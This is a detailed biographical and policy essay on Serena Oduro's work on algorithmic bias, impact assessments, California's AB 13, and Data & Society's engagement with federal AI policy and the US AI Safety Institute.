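# Serena Oduro's career in AI policy

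## From a history degree to technology equity work, 2016–2021

Serena Oduro, who also writes as Serena Dokuaa Oduro, is a US technology policy specialist and poet. She is policy manager at Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute, where she leads US state policy work, according to her staff page (*Serena Oduro*). Much of her work concerns software that makes decisions about people and what governments should require of it before it is used.

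### Automated decisions and bias

Such software is usually called an automated decision system. The term covers both programs that decide something about a person and programs that only help an official or a manager decide. For example, a loan applicant gives a bank her age, income and ZIP code, a program estimates how likely she is to default, and the bank approves or refuses the loan based on that estimate.

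In the Greenlining Institute's February 2021 report *Algorithmic Bias Explained*, Vinhcent Le and Gissela Moya use this case to show how discrimination can happen without anyone intending it. If the bank used to charge unfairly high interest in a mostly Black ZIP code, a program that learns from the bank's old records can pick up that pattern and keep charging more there, even if nobody tells it an applicant's race. Le and Moya call this algorithmic bias, meaning unfair outcomes that favor some groups over others arbitrarily and without justification.

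No general US law forbids algorithmic bias, but older anti-discrimination laws apply in fields such as credit, housing and hiring. They cover two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means the decision-maker intended to discriminate or used a protected trait, such as race or sex, as a reason. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Le and Moya give the example of a hiring program that rejects everyone under six feet tall. Height is not a protected trait, but the program would reject far more women than men. Both kinds of claim are hard to bring against software because rejected applicants may not know that a program was involved.

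An algorithmic impact assessment is a written study of how a system may affect people, done before the system goes into use or while it is running, to catch the problem earlier. For the loan program, the study would explain what the program predicts, which records it learned from, and whether people in some neighborhoods end up paying more. Writing this down does not stop the bank from using the program, so the assessment's effect depends largely on who has to write it and who can act on it. California legislators and lobbyists argued over both questions in the bill Oduro worked on.

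### Education and the Warsaw fellowship

Oduro has a bachelor's degree in history from Seattle University, with minors in philosophy, business, global African studies and Mandarin. The fullest account of her student years is *Serena Oduro* (2019), a profile that the human rights organization Humanity in Action published in May 2019, when she was about to start her final year. It lists all of these minors except global African studies, which appears in later biographies. She studied at the University of Sussex in 2017, through a Fulbright summer institute, and at the University of Ghana in the fall of 2018. The Org's *Serena Oduro*, an entry on a career-listing site, gives her dates at Seattle University as 2016 to 2020, which is consistent with the profile.

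She was also on the university's Ethics Bowl team, which competed against other student teams in reasoning through moral cases before judges. She worked as a marketing intern at the Whitney Museum of American Art and represented students on a college committee on intersectionality and justice. Intersectionality is the idea that disadvantages of race, sex and class combine and cannot be understood separately, and she returns to it in her later writing. In 2019 she planned to get a master's degree in internet policy, but Data & Society lists no degree after her bachelor's.

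A later biography, Tech Policy Press' *Serena Oduro*, traces her interest in "race-conscious technology policy" to experience in genocide studies and technology ethics. She did not major or minor in either. The evidence of her experience in technology ethics is the Ethics Bowl, her philosophy minor and her plan for internet policy. The Org also lists a research post in social media and internet ethics at Seattle University, but no other source confirms it.

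Oduro's only documented link to genocide studies is a fellowship in Warsaw, which Humanity in Action ran from June 7 to July 3, 2019. The program booklet, *2019 HIA Fellowship in Warsaw* (2019), lists her among the 24 fellows. The first week covered Polish politics and human rights and included a session on hate speech and hate crime. The second week covered the histories of minorities, and the fellows spent June 18 on how genocide comes about, with a documentary film and a visit to the site of the Nazi camp at Treblinka. They also worked in teams of three on ways to get people to respond to hate speech. One of the tracks was technical, and its suggested projects included scripts for Facebook chatbots and a simple online game. The booklet was printed before the projects began, so it doesn't show which track Oduro took. A single day on the subject is a narrow basis for "experience in genocide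 studies", and her biographies give no further detail.

### The Greenlining Institute

Oduro entered technology policy as the 2020–2021 Technology Equity Fellow at the Greenlining Institute, a California advocacy organization founded in 1993 that works for economic opportunity in communities of color. Its technology team works on internet access and algorithmic bias, and Oduro seems to have done some work on both.

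*Algorithmic Bias Explained* came out midway through Oduro's fellowship, but the institute credits it to Le, its technology equity attorney, and Moya, the previous year's fellow. It is still the best guide to the position she was working from. Le and Moya accepted automated decisions in principle but wanted laws to make the systems open to inspection. They also argued for what they called algorithmic greenlining, which means designing systems to narrow the racial wealth gap rather than just to avoid widening it. Their model was CalEnviroScreen, a California program that scores some 8,000 census tracts on pollution and poverty. The state uses the scores to direct climate money, and by the institute's count more than $3 billion had gone to disadvantaged communities.

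Two of the report's worst cases involve inaccurate systems rather than clear bias. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system to accuse more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and only about 8 percent of the charges that people appealed were upheld. In Arkansas, a program that allotted Medicaid care contained coding mistakes, one of which affected an estimated 19 percent of the state's beneficiaries. Le and Moya concede there is no evidence that either system made more mistakes about one race or sex than another, but the mistakes harmed people who were out of work or ill. A law that covered only discrimination could have missed both systems, so it matters that the institute's bill also covered accuracy.

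### California's AB 13

The bill was Assembly Bill 13, the Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act of 2021. Greenlining was its sponsor, which in California means an outside group that promotes a bill. Assemblymember Ed Chau was its author, meaning the legislator who carries it.

Chau introduced AB 13 on December 7, 2020, as the law firm O'Melveny reported. He first aimed it at private companies. Any California business that provided people with an automated decision system would have had to keep testing it for bias and assess its discriminatory effects, according to a fact sheet from the Office of Assemblymember Ed Chau, *Assembly Bill (AB) 13* (2021). A similar bill of his had died in committee the year before. In March 2021 he changed AB 13 to cover state purchasing instead. Companies that wanted to sell the state a system for a high-risk use would have to submit an impact assessment,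 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021).

There was an argument for this much smaller target. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021), an analysis for the hearing of July 13, quotes two Berkeley professors who argue that when an agency buys a decision system off the shelf, the vendor's design choices become government policy without input from the public or the agency's own experts. California usually judges bids for information technology on overall value rather than price alone, so the committee saw room to weigh possible harm as well.

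Under the version of June 24, 2021, the process would have run as follows:

1. By January 1, 2023, the California Department of Technology, which oversees the state's computer projects, would publish guidelines for identifying high-risk systems and a sample assessment for bidders to follow.
2. From that date, an agency seeking to buy a system for a high-risk use would encourage each bidder to include an impact assessment in its bid. The bidder would write it, and the agency would have it before choosing a winner.
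3. Within 30 days of awarding the contract, the agency would send the department the winner's assessment, if there was one. It would add a statement on whether members of the public could see the system's results, get an explanation in plain terms, and object.
4. The department could then publish the assessment on its website, leaving out trade secrets.

The assessment would first describe the product, including its vendor and version, its purpose, its benefits compared with the alternatives, and how it gets from data to a result. The bidder would then describe its tests for privacy risks and for inaccurate, unfair or discriminatory decisions, and disclose any potential disparate impact on groups protected by the Unruh Civil Rights Act. That state law guarantees equal treatment by businesses regardless of characteristics such as race, sex, disability and immigration status. Finally, the assessment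 would include the company's policies for finding such impacts and its advice on how to use the system without causing them.

A separate provision required the department to inventory every high-risk system that state agencies were using, developing or planning to buy, and to report to the legislature by July 31, 2023. The June text defined "high-risk" broadly, covering any system that affected someone's legal rights, health or job. Software that decides who gets public benefits would very likely have counted. In July Chau agreed to narrow the category to uses likely to have a "high impact" on a person's rights, health or economic interests, or to pose a material risk of harm through sensitive personal data. He also agreed to have the department repeat the inventory in 2025 and 2027.

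In June, the bill was changed to encourage the assessment instead of requiring it. Business groups still opposed the bill. In a July 15 letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 13 (Chau) Public Contracts* (2021), they warned senators that it would discourage companies from bidding and that its definition of an automated decision system was too broad. They argued that companies would be deterred because an encouraged assessment would become compulsory in practice, since a bid without one would look worse, and because they would have to admit in writing to possible violations of the Unruh Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee disagreed, noting in its analysis that the legislature could make assessments mandatory for everyone if optional ones put some bidders at a disadvantage, and that a company that discovered a discriminatory effect could fix it. On the definition, the bill's supporters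 offered less than a promise of guidance from the department.

The consumer advocacy group Consumer Reports had wanted a stronger bill even when the assessment was still mandatory. It asked for independent review of the assessments, for updates whenever a vendor changed its algorithm, and for coverage of systems that agencies build themselves. These gaps were real. Vendors would have been reporting on their own products without an outside audit, and after June the bill did not stop an agency from buying a system that had no assessment. The inventory looks like the stronger half of the bill because it was a state department's duty and did not depend on bidders volunteering information.

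AB 13 passed its first Assembly committee 9 to 0 in April and the full Assembly 52 to 16 on June 1. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in July, as the Greenlining Institute announced in *Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act Passes Key Committee*. By then the committee listed nine organizations in support and 28 against. The bill later stalled in the Senate and never became law. A broader California bill on impact assessments, AB 2930 of 2024, also failed, and is marked as defunct in *California AB 2930 (Automated decision systems)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

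Oduro's share of this work is hard to judge. Data & Society and Tech Policy Press both say she provided "key support" for Greenlining's sponsorship. Le was the public face of the campaign. He was the contact on the Greenlining Institute's fact sheet, *Assembly Bill 13 (Chau)* (2021), and he represented the institute at the April hearing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Testifies on Automated Decision System Legislation in California* (2021). Supporting a bill's sponsor usually means research, drafting and keeping a coalition together, but there is no record of which of these Oduro did.

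### Black feminism and AI

metaLAB at Harvard, an arts and humanities research group, listed Oduro as an affiliate while she was at Greenlining. Its alumni page, *Serena Oduro*, gives her interests as AI policy, Black feminism, African philosophy and Black interiority, and mentions a "poetic guide" that Meatspace Press was about to publish.

The guide appeared in 2021 as a seven-page chapter, "Do we need AI or do we need Black feminisms?", in *Fake AI*, a book of essays on AI hype edited by Frederike Kaltheuner (Neural Archive's *Fake AI* has the full contents). Oduro alternates short poems with paragraphs of argument. She starts from a claim she takes to be basic to Black feminism, that every technology has consequences for race, gender and class, and that these forms of oppression reinforce each other. She concludes that nobody should accept an algorithm as race-neutral just because its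 designer says it is. She also considers avoiding discrimination too low a goal and argues that AI should actively benefit Black women and other marginalized groups. If a system fails the guide's questions, she recommends "seriously considering" that it may be hype, snake oil or pseudoscience.

The first of four questions is whether the algorithm increases the well-being of Black women, as individuals, in their relationships and as a community. A system that treats white content as the default fails this test. The second is whether the algorithm is less biased than a Black feminist would be. The third is whether Black feminists should be "hyped" about it, on the reasoning that what frees them will tend to free others too. The fourth is why AI is the solution at all, which includes who designed the system, who sorts people into groups, whether the aim is less bias or more profit, and whether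 the job should go to Black women who probably know the answer already.

The second question is the most demanding. Oduro holds software to the standard of someone who has thought hard about prejudice, and rejects the comparison that defenders of automated lending or hiring often make with the people it replaces. By their standard, a program only somewhat less prejudiced than the average loan officer is an improvement. One can object that a modest improvement is still worth having for the woman who gets her loan this year. The "snake oil" conclusion is also less precise than it looks, since a system can do exactly what its maker advertises and still do harm. But the last question is a practical one for any public agency, and AB 13 included a version of it in the line about benefits compared with the alternatives.

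Oduro also objects that research on fairness in AI flattens the differences among Black women and overlooks people at the intersections of several groups. In a hypothetical example, a lender gets 100 applications each from Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and approves 40, 60, 60 and 40 of them, respectively. Black and white applicants both have an approval rate of 50 percent, and so do women and men. Checking race and sex separately would reveal no disparity, although Black women fare much worse than either Black men or white women.

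She presented the guide on June 8, 2021, at an online conference for women in technology. The program, WomenTech Network's *Serena Oduro* (2021), advertised five questions, but the published guide and the organizers' automatic summary of the talk, *AI Needs Black Feminism*, both have four. According to the summary, she argued that AI systems trained on historical data tend to repeat past racism, and that existing discrimination law is poorly suited to them. One of her examples was Amazon's experimental recruiting program, which had learned to mark down women's résumés. Her conclusion, "Liberation should lead, / Technology should support," also closes the guide.

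She has kept returning to the theme, first in a poetry residency and, since becoming policy manager, in a lecture for Index Greenpoint in Brooklyn called *Do We Need AI or Do We Need Black Feminisms?*. At the time of the earlier talk, in 2021, she was still a fellow at Greenlining. When *Fake AI* came out later that year, her note at the end of the chapter listed her new job as a policy research analyst at Data & Society.

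## Research analyst at Data & Society, 2021–2023

Data & Society had only recently set up a policy team when Oduro joined. The social media researcher danah boyd founded the institute in 2013 to study the social, ethical and legal issues that data-driven technology creates. According to its *About Us*, it now also studies automation and AI and uses its research to shape policy. It refuses funding that would interfere with its work, according to its home page.

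Data & Society's first policy director, Brittany Smith, started on February 1, 2021, after ten years at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Data & Society (2021) described her job as bringing the institute's research to government, the tech industry and civil society groups. The policy team does this mainly through policy briefs, op-eds and written comments to federal agencies, which Data & Society's *Policy Engagement* (2024) lists with their authors. Oduro often co-authored with the institute's researchers.

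Oduro joined Data & Society between June and December 2021. Her biography in a journal article dated November 11, 2022 lists her as a research analyst on the policy team. By February 22, 2023, she was a senior policy analyst. She was probably promoted between those dates, though possibly earlier, since a journal biography can be months old by the time it appears.

### Tracking home care visits

Her first documented work there was a brief on electronic visit verification, a system in which home care aides for disabled or older people clock in and out of visits, usually with a phone app that records their location. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires states to use such systems for home care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Officials wanted to stop providers from billing for visits that never took place.

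Alexandra Mateescu, a Data & Society researcher, interviewed advocates, activists and twenty workers and clients for the report *Electronic Visit Verification*. She found that apps that track the worker also track the client. According to *Electronic Visit Verification Surveils Homecare Workers and Clients*, a post on the labor law blog OnLabor, some apps draw a virtual boundary around the client's home and require the aide to be inside it when she clocks in or out. This makes it harder for a client to meet her aide at a clinic or a park. Some states flag every location outside the home, while others let people enter planned stops in advance.

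Oduro, Smith and Mateescu discussed the policy consequences in a companion brief, also called *Electronic Visit Verification*. They argue that governments sideline questions of inequality and accountability when they try to solve structural problems with technical fixes, and that systems meant to catch fraud end up policing people who depend on public benefits. They say those people have to fight for services they have a right to, often without a clear way to appeal. *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* (Ming, Tolera and colleagues, 2025) dates the brief to 2021 and cites it on the risk that monitoring builds in ableist assumptions about what care looks like.

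Twenty interviews can reveal a harm but not how common it is. A state has a good reason to check visits, since a client whose aide doesn't come may go without food or medicine. But it can check that a visit happened without penalizing a trip to the park, and the brief is most convincing on that point. The pressure has since grown, and slides from May 2026 by the Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association (2026), a trade group, describe the federal Medicaid agency encouraging Maine to investigate providers with unusually many visits entered or changed by hand. Honest providers could attract suspicion too, because manual entry is one way to deal with a visit that doesn't fit the app.

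### "Obligations to assess"

In 2022, Oduro published *Obligations to assess* in the data science journal *Patterns* with Emanuel Moss, an anthropologist at Intel Labs, and Jacob Metcalf, a technology ethicist who directs Data & Society's AI on the Ground program. The article addresses the effects on people that developers miss when they test only whether a system works. For example, an app can limit the movements of home care clients who may never use it themselves.

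They wrote mainly for developers, who are used to measuring error rates and efficiency. New laws, they argued, would also oblige developers to find out what their systems do to individuals, communities and society. They compared four measures:

- The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in the US Congress, would have made companies assess the automated systems they use for critical decisions in fields such as jobs, housing, credit and health care.
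- New York City's Int. 1894, which the City Council passed at the end of 2021, requires bias audits of software that screens job applicants and employees.
- California's AB 13, Greenlining's bill on state purchasing, had already stalled.
- The EU AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, bans some systems outright and sorts others by risk. Developers of high-risk systems have to carry out a "conformity assessment", a documented check that the system meets the act's requirements.

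Two of the four are now in force. Int. 1894 became Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023. The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, with its duties phased in over several years. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by more than a year. The Algorithmic Accountability Act expired when that Congress ended in January 2023, and its sponsors have since reintroduced it, but it has not passed. A federal privacy bill with similar assessment duties, which had seemed more likely to pass when the article came out, expired at the same time.

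Oduro and colleagues saw the federal bill's duty to consult as an important opportunity to document harms. Companies would have had to talk to their own staff and to outsiders, including auditors and representatives of affected groups, unless this was prohibitively difficult. A tenants' group, for example, might know about a harm that no one had thought to measure. But the company would still have run the assessment, and Oduro and colleagues admitted that communities would mostly have been heard through advocacy organizations. The European proposal rested more explicitly on human rights, but critics said it paid less attention to the people affected. For developers, the two proposals were fairly similar because both involved tracking many of the same features of a system before and after its release.

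The measures also differed in what the public would learn. Under Int. 1894, employers have to tell applicants that they are using such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. Applicants can also ask what data it collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. To answer, an employer has to know which algorithms it is using, including any that its vendor's product relies on. Under the federal bill, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would have published summaries of companies' assessments in a public repository. The 2019 version left publication optional. The summaries would have kept much of the detail private, and the authors expected disputes over their contents.

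### The four-fifths rule and its limits

The article's third theme is discrimination. Most of the measures rely on disparate impact, which concerns results rather than intent. Developers often use the four-fifths rule to detect it. They divide the selection rate of the disadvantaged group by the selection rate of the advantaged group, and treat a result below 0.8 as suspect.

Suppose a hiring program selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.6, well below the threshold of 0.8. The program would have to select at least 40 of the Black applicants to reach the threshold. In a legal case, an employer with a low ratio can still argue that the practice is necessary for the job, and the applicants can reply that a less discriminatory practice would work just as well.

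The rule is easy to apply, but the ratio doesn't account for sample size. Selecting 3 of 10 people from one group and 5 of 10 from another also gives 0.6, although a difference of two people could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on which groups the developer compares. In Oduro's lending example from *Fake AI*, the ratio is 1.0 for race and sex separately, but 40 to 60 (about 0.67) for Black women compared with Black men. New York City's rules now require ratios for combinations of race and sex, but they set no passing score.

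Oduro and colleagues also say the rule lacks a clear empirical basis and became popular partly because it suits machine learning, where developers can adjust a program until its numbers improve. Testing the numbers directs attention to the program and away from the reasons for building it. They also argue that many statistical methods treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, although societies construct racial categories and draw them differently. A single measure for a platform that operates in the United States, Europe and Brazil may therefore make little sense. A group that officials don't recognize may have to win recognition before anyone measures how a system treats it.

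They also warn that treating race as a fixed attribute encourages the mistaken belief that a system can't be racist if its developers delete race from the data. This is a good argument against that belief but a weaker one against statistical testing. The four-fifths rule compares outcomes, so it could expose a lender whose program doesn't use race but charges more in Black ZIP codes. The objection about purpose is harder to answer, because a visit-tracking app could treat every racial group identically and still keep all its clients at home.

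The article offers less on what to do instead. The authors want developers, lawyers, social scientists and affected communities to work out better methods together, but consultation doesn't provide a threshold like 0.8, and a regulator needs some point at which a company has failed. The federal bill didn't specify how companies should test for differences between groups, which the authors generously called a task for later rather than a flaw. They saw a different obstacle in Europe, where many data practices bar companies from collecting the demographic information needed to test for discrimination. The final EU act partly addresses this by allowing developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions.

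### The FTC comment and a new policy director

Also in November 2022, Oduro was first author of the institute's comment to the FTC. The agency had asked whether it should write new rules on data security and commercial surveillance, meaning how companies collect and profit from people's data. Her co-authors were Sareeta Amrute, Jenna Burrell, Robyn Caplan, Amanda Lenhart, Mateescu, Metcalf and Meg Young.

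In Data & Society's *Response to the FTC's Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2022), they told the FTC to write such rules. They said the rules should make companies assess their practices openly, give people a way to seek redress, and address the particular ways surveillance hurts groups that civil rights law protects. The rules should also give researchers access to platforms' data, since outsiders can hardly document harms without it. They also wanted protection for workers, whose employers use surveillance to control them, and for children and teenagers, but cautioned that rules should respect young people's different needs and their place in a family. The FTC had not proposed a rule when the Biden administration ended.

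In February 2023 Brian J. Chen became director of policy. He was a lawyer who had led campaigns for app-based workers at the National Employment Law Project and had earlier helped monitor court-ordered police reform in Cleveland. Data & Society (2023) announced that he would lead the policy engagement team and focus on algorithmic accountability. Oduro was the only team member named in the announcement. Chen still directs policy at the institute, and he and Oduro later wrote a brief opposing a ban on state AI regulation.

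### What counts as accountability

The next request came in April 2023 from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications and technology policy. The NTIA (2023) asked which measures could give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective and safe. Oduro answered on June 12 with Metcalf and Ranjit Singh, a researcher in the AI on the Ground program.

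Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023) begins by distinguishing three terms that people often use interchangeably. An audit checks whether a system works as its developer claims, or as a contract or independent standard requires. An impact assessment examines the system's effects on people, communities and the environment. Certification means that an independent body confirms that a system has met published criteria. For a visit-tracking app, an auditor might check whether it records locations correctly, while an assessor would ask whether clients have stopped going out. A state could decide to buy only certified apps, but certification wouldn't establish whether tracking clients was a good idea.

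The distinction matters because a company could pass a narrow technical audit and present it as proof that its product is harmless. Oduro, Singh and Metcalf accepted that developers will always assess their own systems, but they worried about developers also choosing what to measure. They proposed that developers document the expected impacts of a system and submit the documents, or a summary, to a federal agency. The agency would require consultation with people the system might affect, make developers address harms they could reduce by changing the system's design or use, and publish parts of the documentation, which people could then use to challenge a company in court.

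This went well beyond AB 13, which in its final form only encouraged vendors to report on their own products. The authors also wanted fixed triggers for AI assessments, similar to those in US environmental law, which requires an assessment when, for example, a project receives federal money. One such trigger would be a company building a model into a product, since an assessment just before launch may come too late to change the design. The authors wanted assessments and audits to continue after release as well, because predictions about harm can be wrong.

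Independent assessors who depend on the industry for work or reputation may go easy on it, so the authors suggested pooled or alternative funding. They also called for a federal privacy law and for research on how affected people could take part in assessments. They were less clear about which agency would do all this. They wanted AI rules to build on existing regulation in fields such as health care and finance, which suggests several regulators, but much of their plan reads as if there would be only one.

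The agency received roughly 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). Its final report, in March 2024, recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems as needed. This is close to part of what Oduro and her co-authors wanted, but with so many comments, there is little basis for crediting theirs with the recommendation.

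### A national strategy for AI

On July 7, 2023, Oduro, Chen and Sorelle Friedler sent a broader comment to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing a national AI strategy. Friedler, a computer scientist and senior policy fellow at the institute, had worked at that office on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The nonbinding Blueprint, released in October 2022, sets out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

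Data & Society's three-author *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information* (2023) argues that reducing risk is not enough. A risk is something that may happen, such as a program wrongly denying someone a benefit. Some harms of AI, it says, are closer to certain, such as the energy use of large language models and the industry's dependence on badly paid data workers, neither of which better testing will remove.

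They asked the White House for six things:

1. Apply the Blueprint across the federal government, with no exception for law enforcement.
2. Direct AI development toward public goals, such as preventing cancer deaths or helping farmers adapt to global warming.
3. Ban uses that do too much harm.
4. Limit job losses and improve the jobs of people who label data and check AI outputs.
5. Fund education in computer science and in sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with the people, institutions and power relations around it.
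6. Work with Congress on AI legislation.

The request about the federal government, which has the most concrete evidence behind it, was for agencies' inventories of their AI systems to be complete and to include bias tests and impact assessments. Agencies already had to publish these inventories, but the Justice Department had left out a tool that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending, even though its own research institute had reported racial bias in the tool. The Department of Homeland Security had left out an asylum app's facial recognition, which had worked poorly for Black applicants. AB 13 had also included an inventory, and these omissions show that a legal duty to publish one achieves little if nobody checks it.

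Their example of a use to ban was police software that is supposed to read people's emotions. They doubted that it would ever work, but they supported a ban even if it did, because they thought accurate software would be worse for freedom of thought. They also wanted people to be able to get basic needs such as housing without having to accept constant surveillance.

The proposal on jobs is less persuasive. It calls for a doctor to give an expert opinion on any medical decision and a hiring manager to have the final say on any ranking of candidates, in order to protect both the public and jobs. But people tend to defer to a computer's recommendation, a habit known as automation bias, and a manager who approves every ranking keeps her job without protecting anyone. Oduro had cited automation bias a month earlier, in the comment to the NTIA, as one reason victims struggle to prove harm in court.

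The authors also told the government not to support AI where it can't plausibly serve a public goal. This is close to the last question in Oduro's Black feminist guide, why AI is the solution in the first place, but it isn't clear which of the three authors contributed it. Oduro returned to the request for sociotechnical expertise in a 2024 brief with Tamara Kneese.

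## Senior policy analyst: social science expertise and the US AI Safety Institute, up to 2025

Oduro was still a senior policy analyst in April 2024 and had become policy manager by June 2025. As senior analyst, she led Data & Society's involvement in the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body for AI testing, according to her staff page from that time. She also answered federal agencies' requests for comment and organized joint work with other groups. She wanted to bring together advocates, officials, people who build AI systems, and researchers who study AI's social effects.

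In April 2024, Data & Society's official biography of her still included the line about genocide studies and technology ethics. An apparently later version drops it and credits her with a "sociotechnical and rights-forward approach to AI governance". Her concerns had changed less than the new wording suggests, since discrimination was still her main example when she argued about the AI Safety Institute's agenda.

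### The US AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department founded the Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance that companies adopt voluntarily. NIST (2023) announced that the institute would work with other agencies to evaluate AI systems' capabilities, limitations, risks and impacts. It would also help build environments for testing AI and share methods with allied countries. The institute could not fine a company or keep a model off the market, so its influence depended on whether others used its methods.

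NIST also set up a consortium through which outsiders could contribute. NIST's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), appeared on November 2, and organizations had a month to express interest. NIST launched the consortium in February 2024 so that AI companies, universities, government researchers and civil society groups could work on guidelines together. It later counted more than 280 participating organizations.

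On November 17, 2023, NIST held a public workshop with 45 minutes scheduled for feedback on the consortium's working groups (NIST, 2023). In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) recalls that one of the proposed groups, Society and Technology, was to focus on standards and on putting NIST's guidance on AI risk into practice. She asked NIST to keep that group and to take up civil society's concerns in all the others too. She argued that bias can appear in any area of AI safety, including evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and work on AI-generated content. For example, a red team that only checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon won't notice if it gives worse medical advice to people who write in dialect.

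According to Oduro, NIST did not act on the request, and the Society and Technology group became Safety & Security. Civil society organizations thus lost the group closest to their concerns without gaining a firm place in the others. Oduro published this account nineteen months later, in an article criticizing the government, and no other participant seems to have described the change. But it fits the guidelines NIST listed when it launched the consortium, which covered red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking, with no separate item on society.

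The Safety Institute's new name doesn't prove that NIST stopped listening to outside views. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) describes a September 2024 session where the Safety Institute's leaders and staff heard from academics and civil society leaders. Oduro says that NIST's work under Biden often dealt with bias inadequately, but she doesn't say that it always did.

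In March 2024, Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, also led a civil society appeal to the commerce secretary, who oversees NIST. They asked her to make clear that NIST should define "AI safety" broadly enough to cover all the harms algorithms cause, according to the center's *CDT AI Governance Lab Tackles Measuring AI Bias* (2024). But a broader definition would change little if nobody at the agency knew how to study those harms, and Oduro turned to that problem next.

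### Society and technology as one system

In May 2024, Data & Society published two briefs. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf explain the approach and thank Oduro for her comments. Oduro and Tamara Kneese wrote the other, on the experts governments need to put the approach into practice.

The word "sociotechnical" goes back to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and work slowdowns wiped out the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute watched and interviewed the miners. The miners had previously worked in small, stable teams, each responsible for its own tunnel and paid by the weight of its coal. The machines needed many workers at once, which broke up the teams and ended the pride and rivalry that had kept them working hard. The researchers concluded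 that the owner had to treat the machinery and the miners' social structure as a single system.

Chen and Metcalf's modern example is SepsisWatch, a program at Duke University Hospital that helps staff identify sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had considered physicians' expertise but not the nurses and technicians who would do most of the work of using the program and interpreting its results. The program succeeded partly because these staff found new ways of working with it. A test of its accuracy on old patient records would not have measured their contribution.

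Chen and Metcalf want policymakers to ask what systems surround a technology, what problem it can actually solve, and what inequalities of power are involved. To illustrate the second question, they return to the visit-tracking apps that Mateescu studied, which were supposed to make home care more efficient but burdened the aides instead. For the third, they describe how OpenAI tried to keep toxic language out of GPT-3. It needed examples of such language to train a filter that would protect users, so a contractor in Kenya hired poorly paid workers to read and label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence.

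*Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, a companion sheet by Chen and Metcalf, turns this approach into policy recommendations. They want governments to stop using AI that doesn't work in practice, guarantee human review when it fails, and ban it from decisions on public benefits, however accurate it is. The ban doesn't follow from the approach itself, because if a system's effects depend on its setting, an agency would have to study the setting before it could rule out every use.

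Chen's *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective* (2024) applied the two briefs to a plan for AI legislation that a group of US senators released on May 15, the same day as Oduro and Kneese's brief. The senators wanted to judge risk by capabilities, using measures such as a model's size and computing power. Chen objected that ordinary technology can do the same harm as the most advanced. Michigan's unemployment system supports this point, since it falsely accused people of fraud years before the current generation of AI.

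### The case for social scientists

Kneese directed Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab. She studies technology through the people who make and use it. Earlier, on Intel's "Green Software" team, she researched the culture of developers working on decarbonization software. She also wrote *Death Glitch*, a book on techno-solutionism, the belief that social problems have simple technical solutions. In *5 questions for Data and Society's Tamara Kneese* (Robertson, 2024), she called climate technology overhyped because its promoters rarely show measurable results.

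*AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (Oduro and Kneese, 2024) starts from the fact that a system can work as designed and still fail in use. It cites an analysis by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe of two autonomous vehicle crashes. The brief says official investigations found that the vehicles had appropriate safety features, but that the human operators rarely used them or used them hesitantly. This shows why investigators have to study behavior as well as machinery. It is weaker evidence that engineers can't study behavior, because an unused safety feature may be badly designed.

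Their first argument concerns generative AI. An assessor can list the likely effects of a program that screens tenants, because its purpose and the people it affects are known. A general-purpose model may help one person write a poem and another apply for asylum, so no list of its uses is complete. Oduro and Kneese suggest watching how people use such models. In a University of Washington study, researchers spent several months recording their own use of generative AI and their reflections on it, to see how well it served people with disabilities. They found subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of the results. A study like this can reveal problems that standard tests miss, but measuring how often they occur among millions of users would require a larger test.

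The second argument is about audits and impact assessments, which Oduro had distinguished from each other in her 2023 comment to the NTIA. Oduro and Kneese repeat the comment's warning about developers who audit themselves, and add that assessments only experts can read do little for public accountability. Their best example is the history of housing audits. With federal support, researchers and community organizations ran large studies that exposed discrimination against Black homebuyers and tenants. Researchers in such studies typically send out Black and white testers with similar finances and compare how landlords or agents treat them.

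The method carries over well to software, because testers don't need to see a landlord's program to find out whether it treats similar applicants differently. Oduro and Kneese also recommend crowdsourced audits, in which users donate their data for researchers to check for discrimination. But volunteers may differ from other users. A housing audit works largely because its designers match the testers and count the results carefully, which takes statistics as well as social science.

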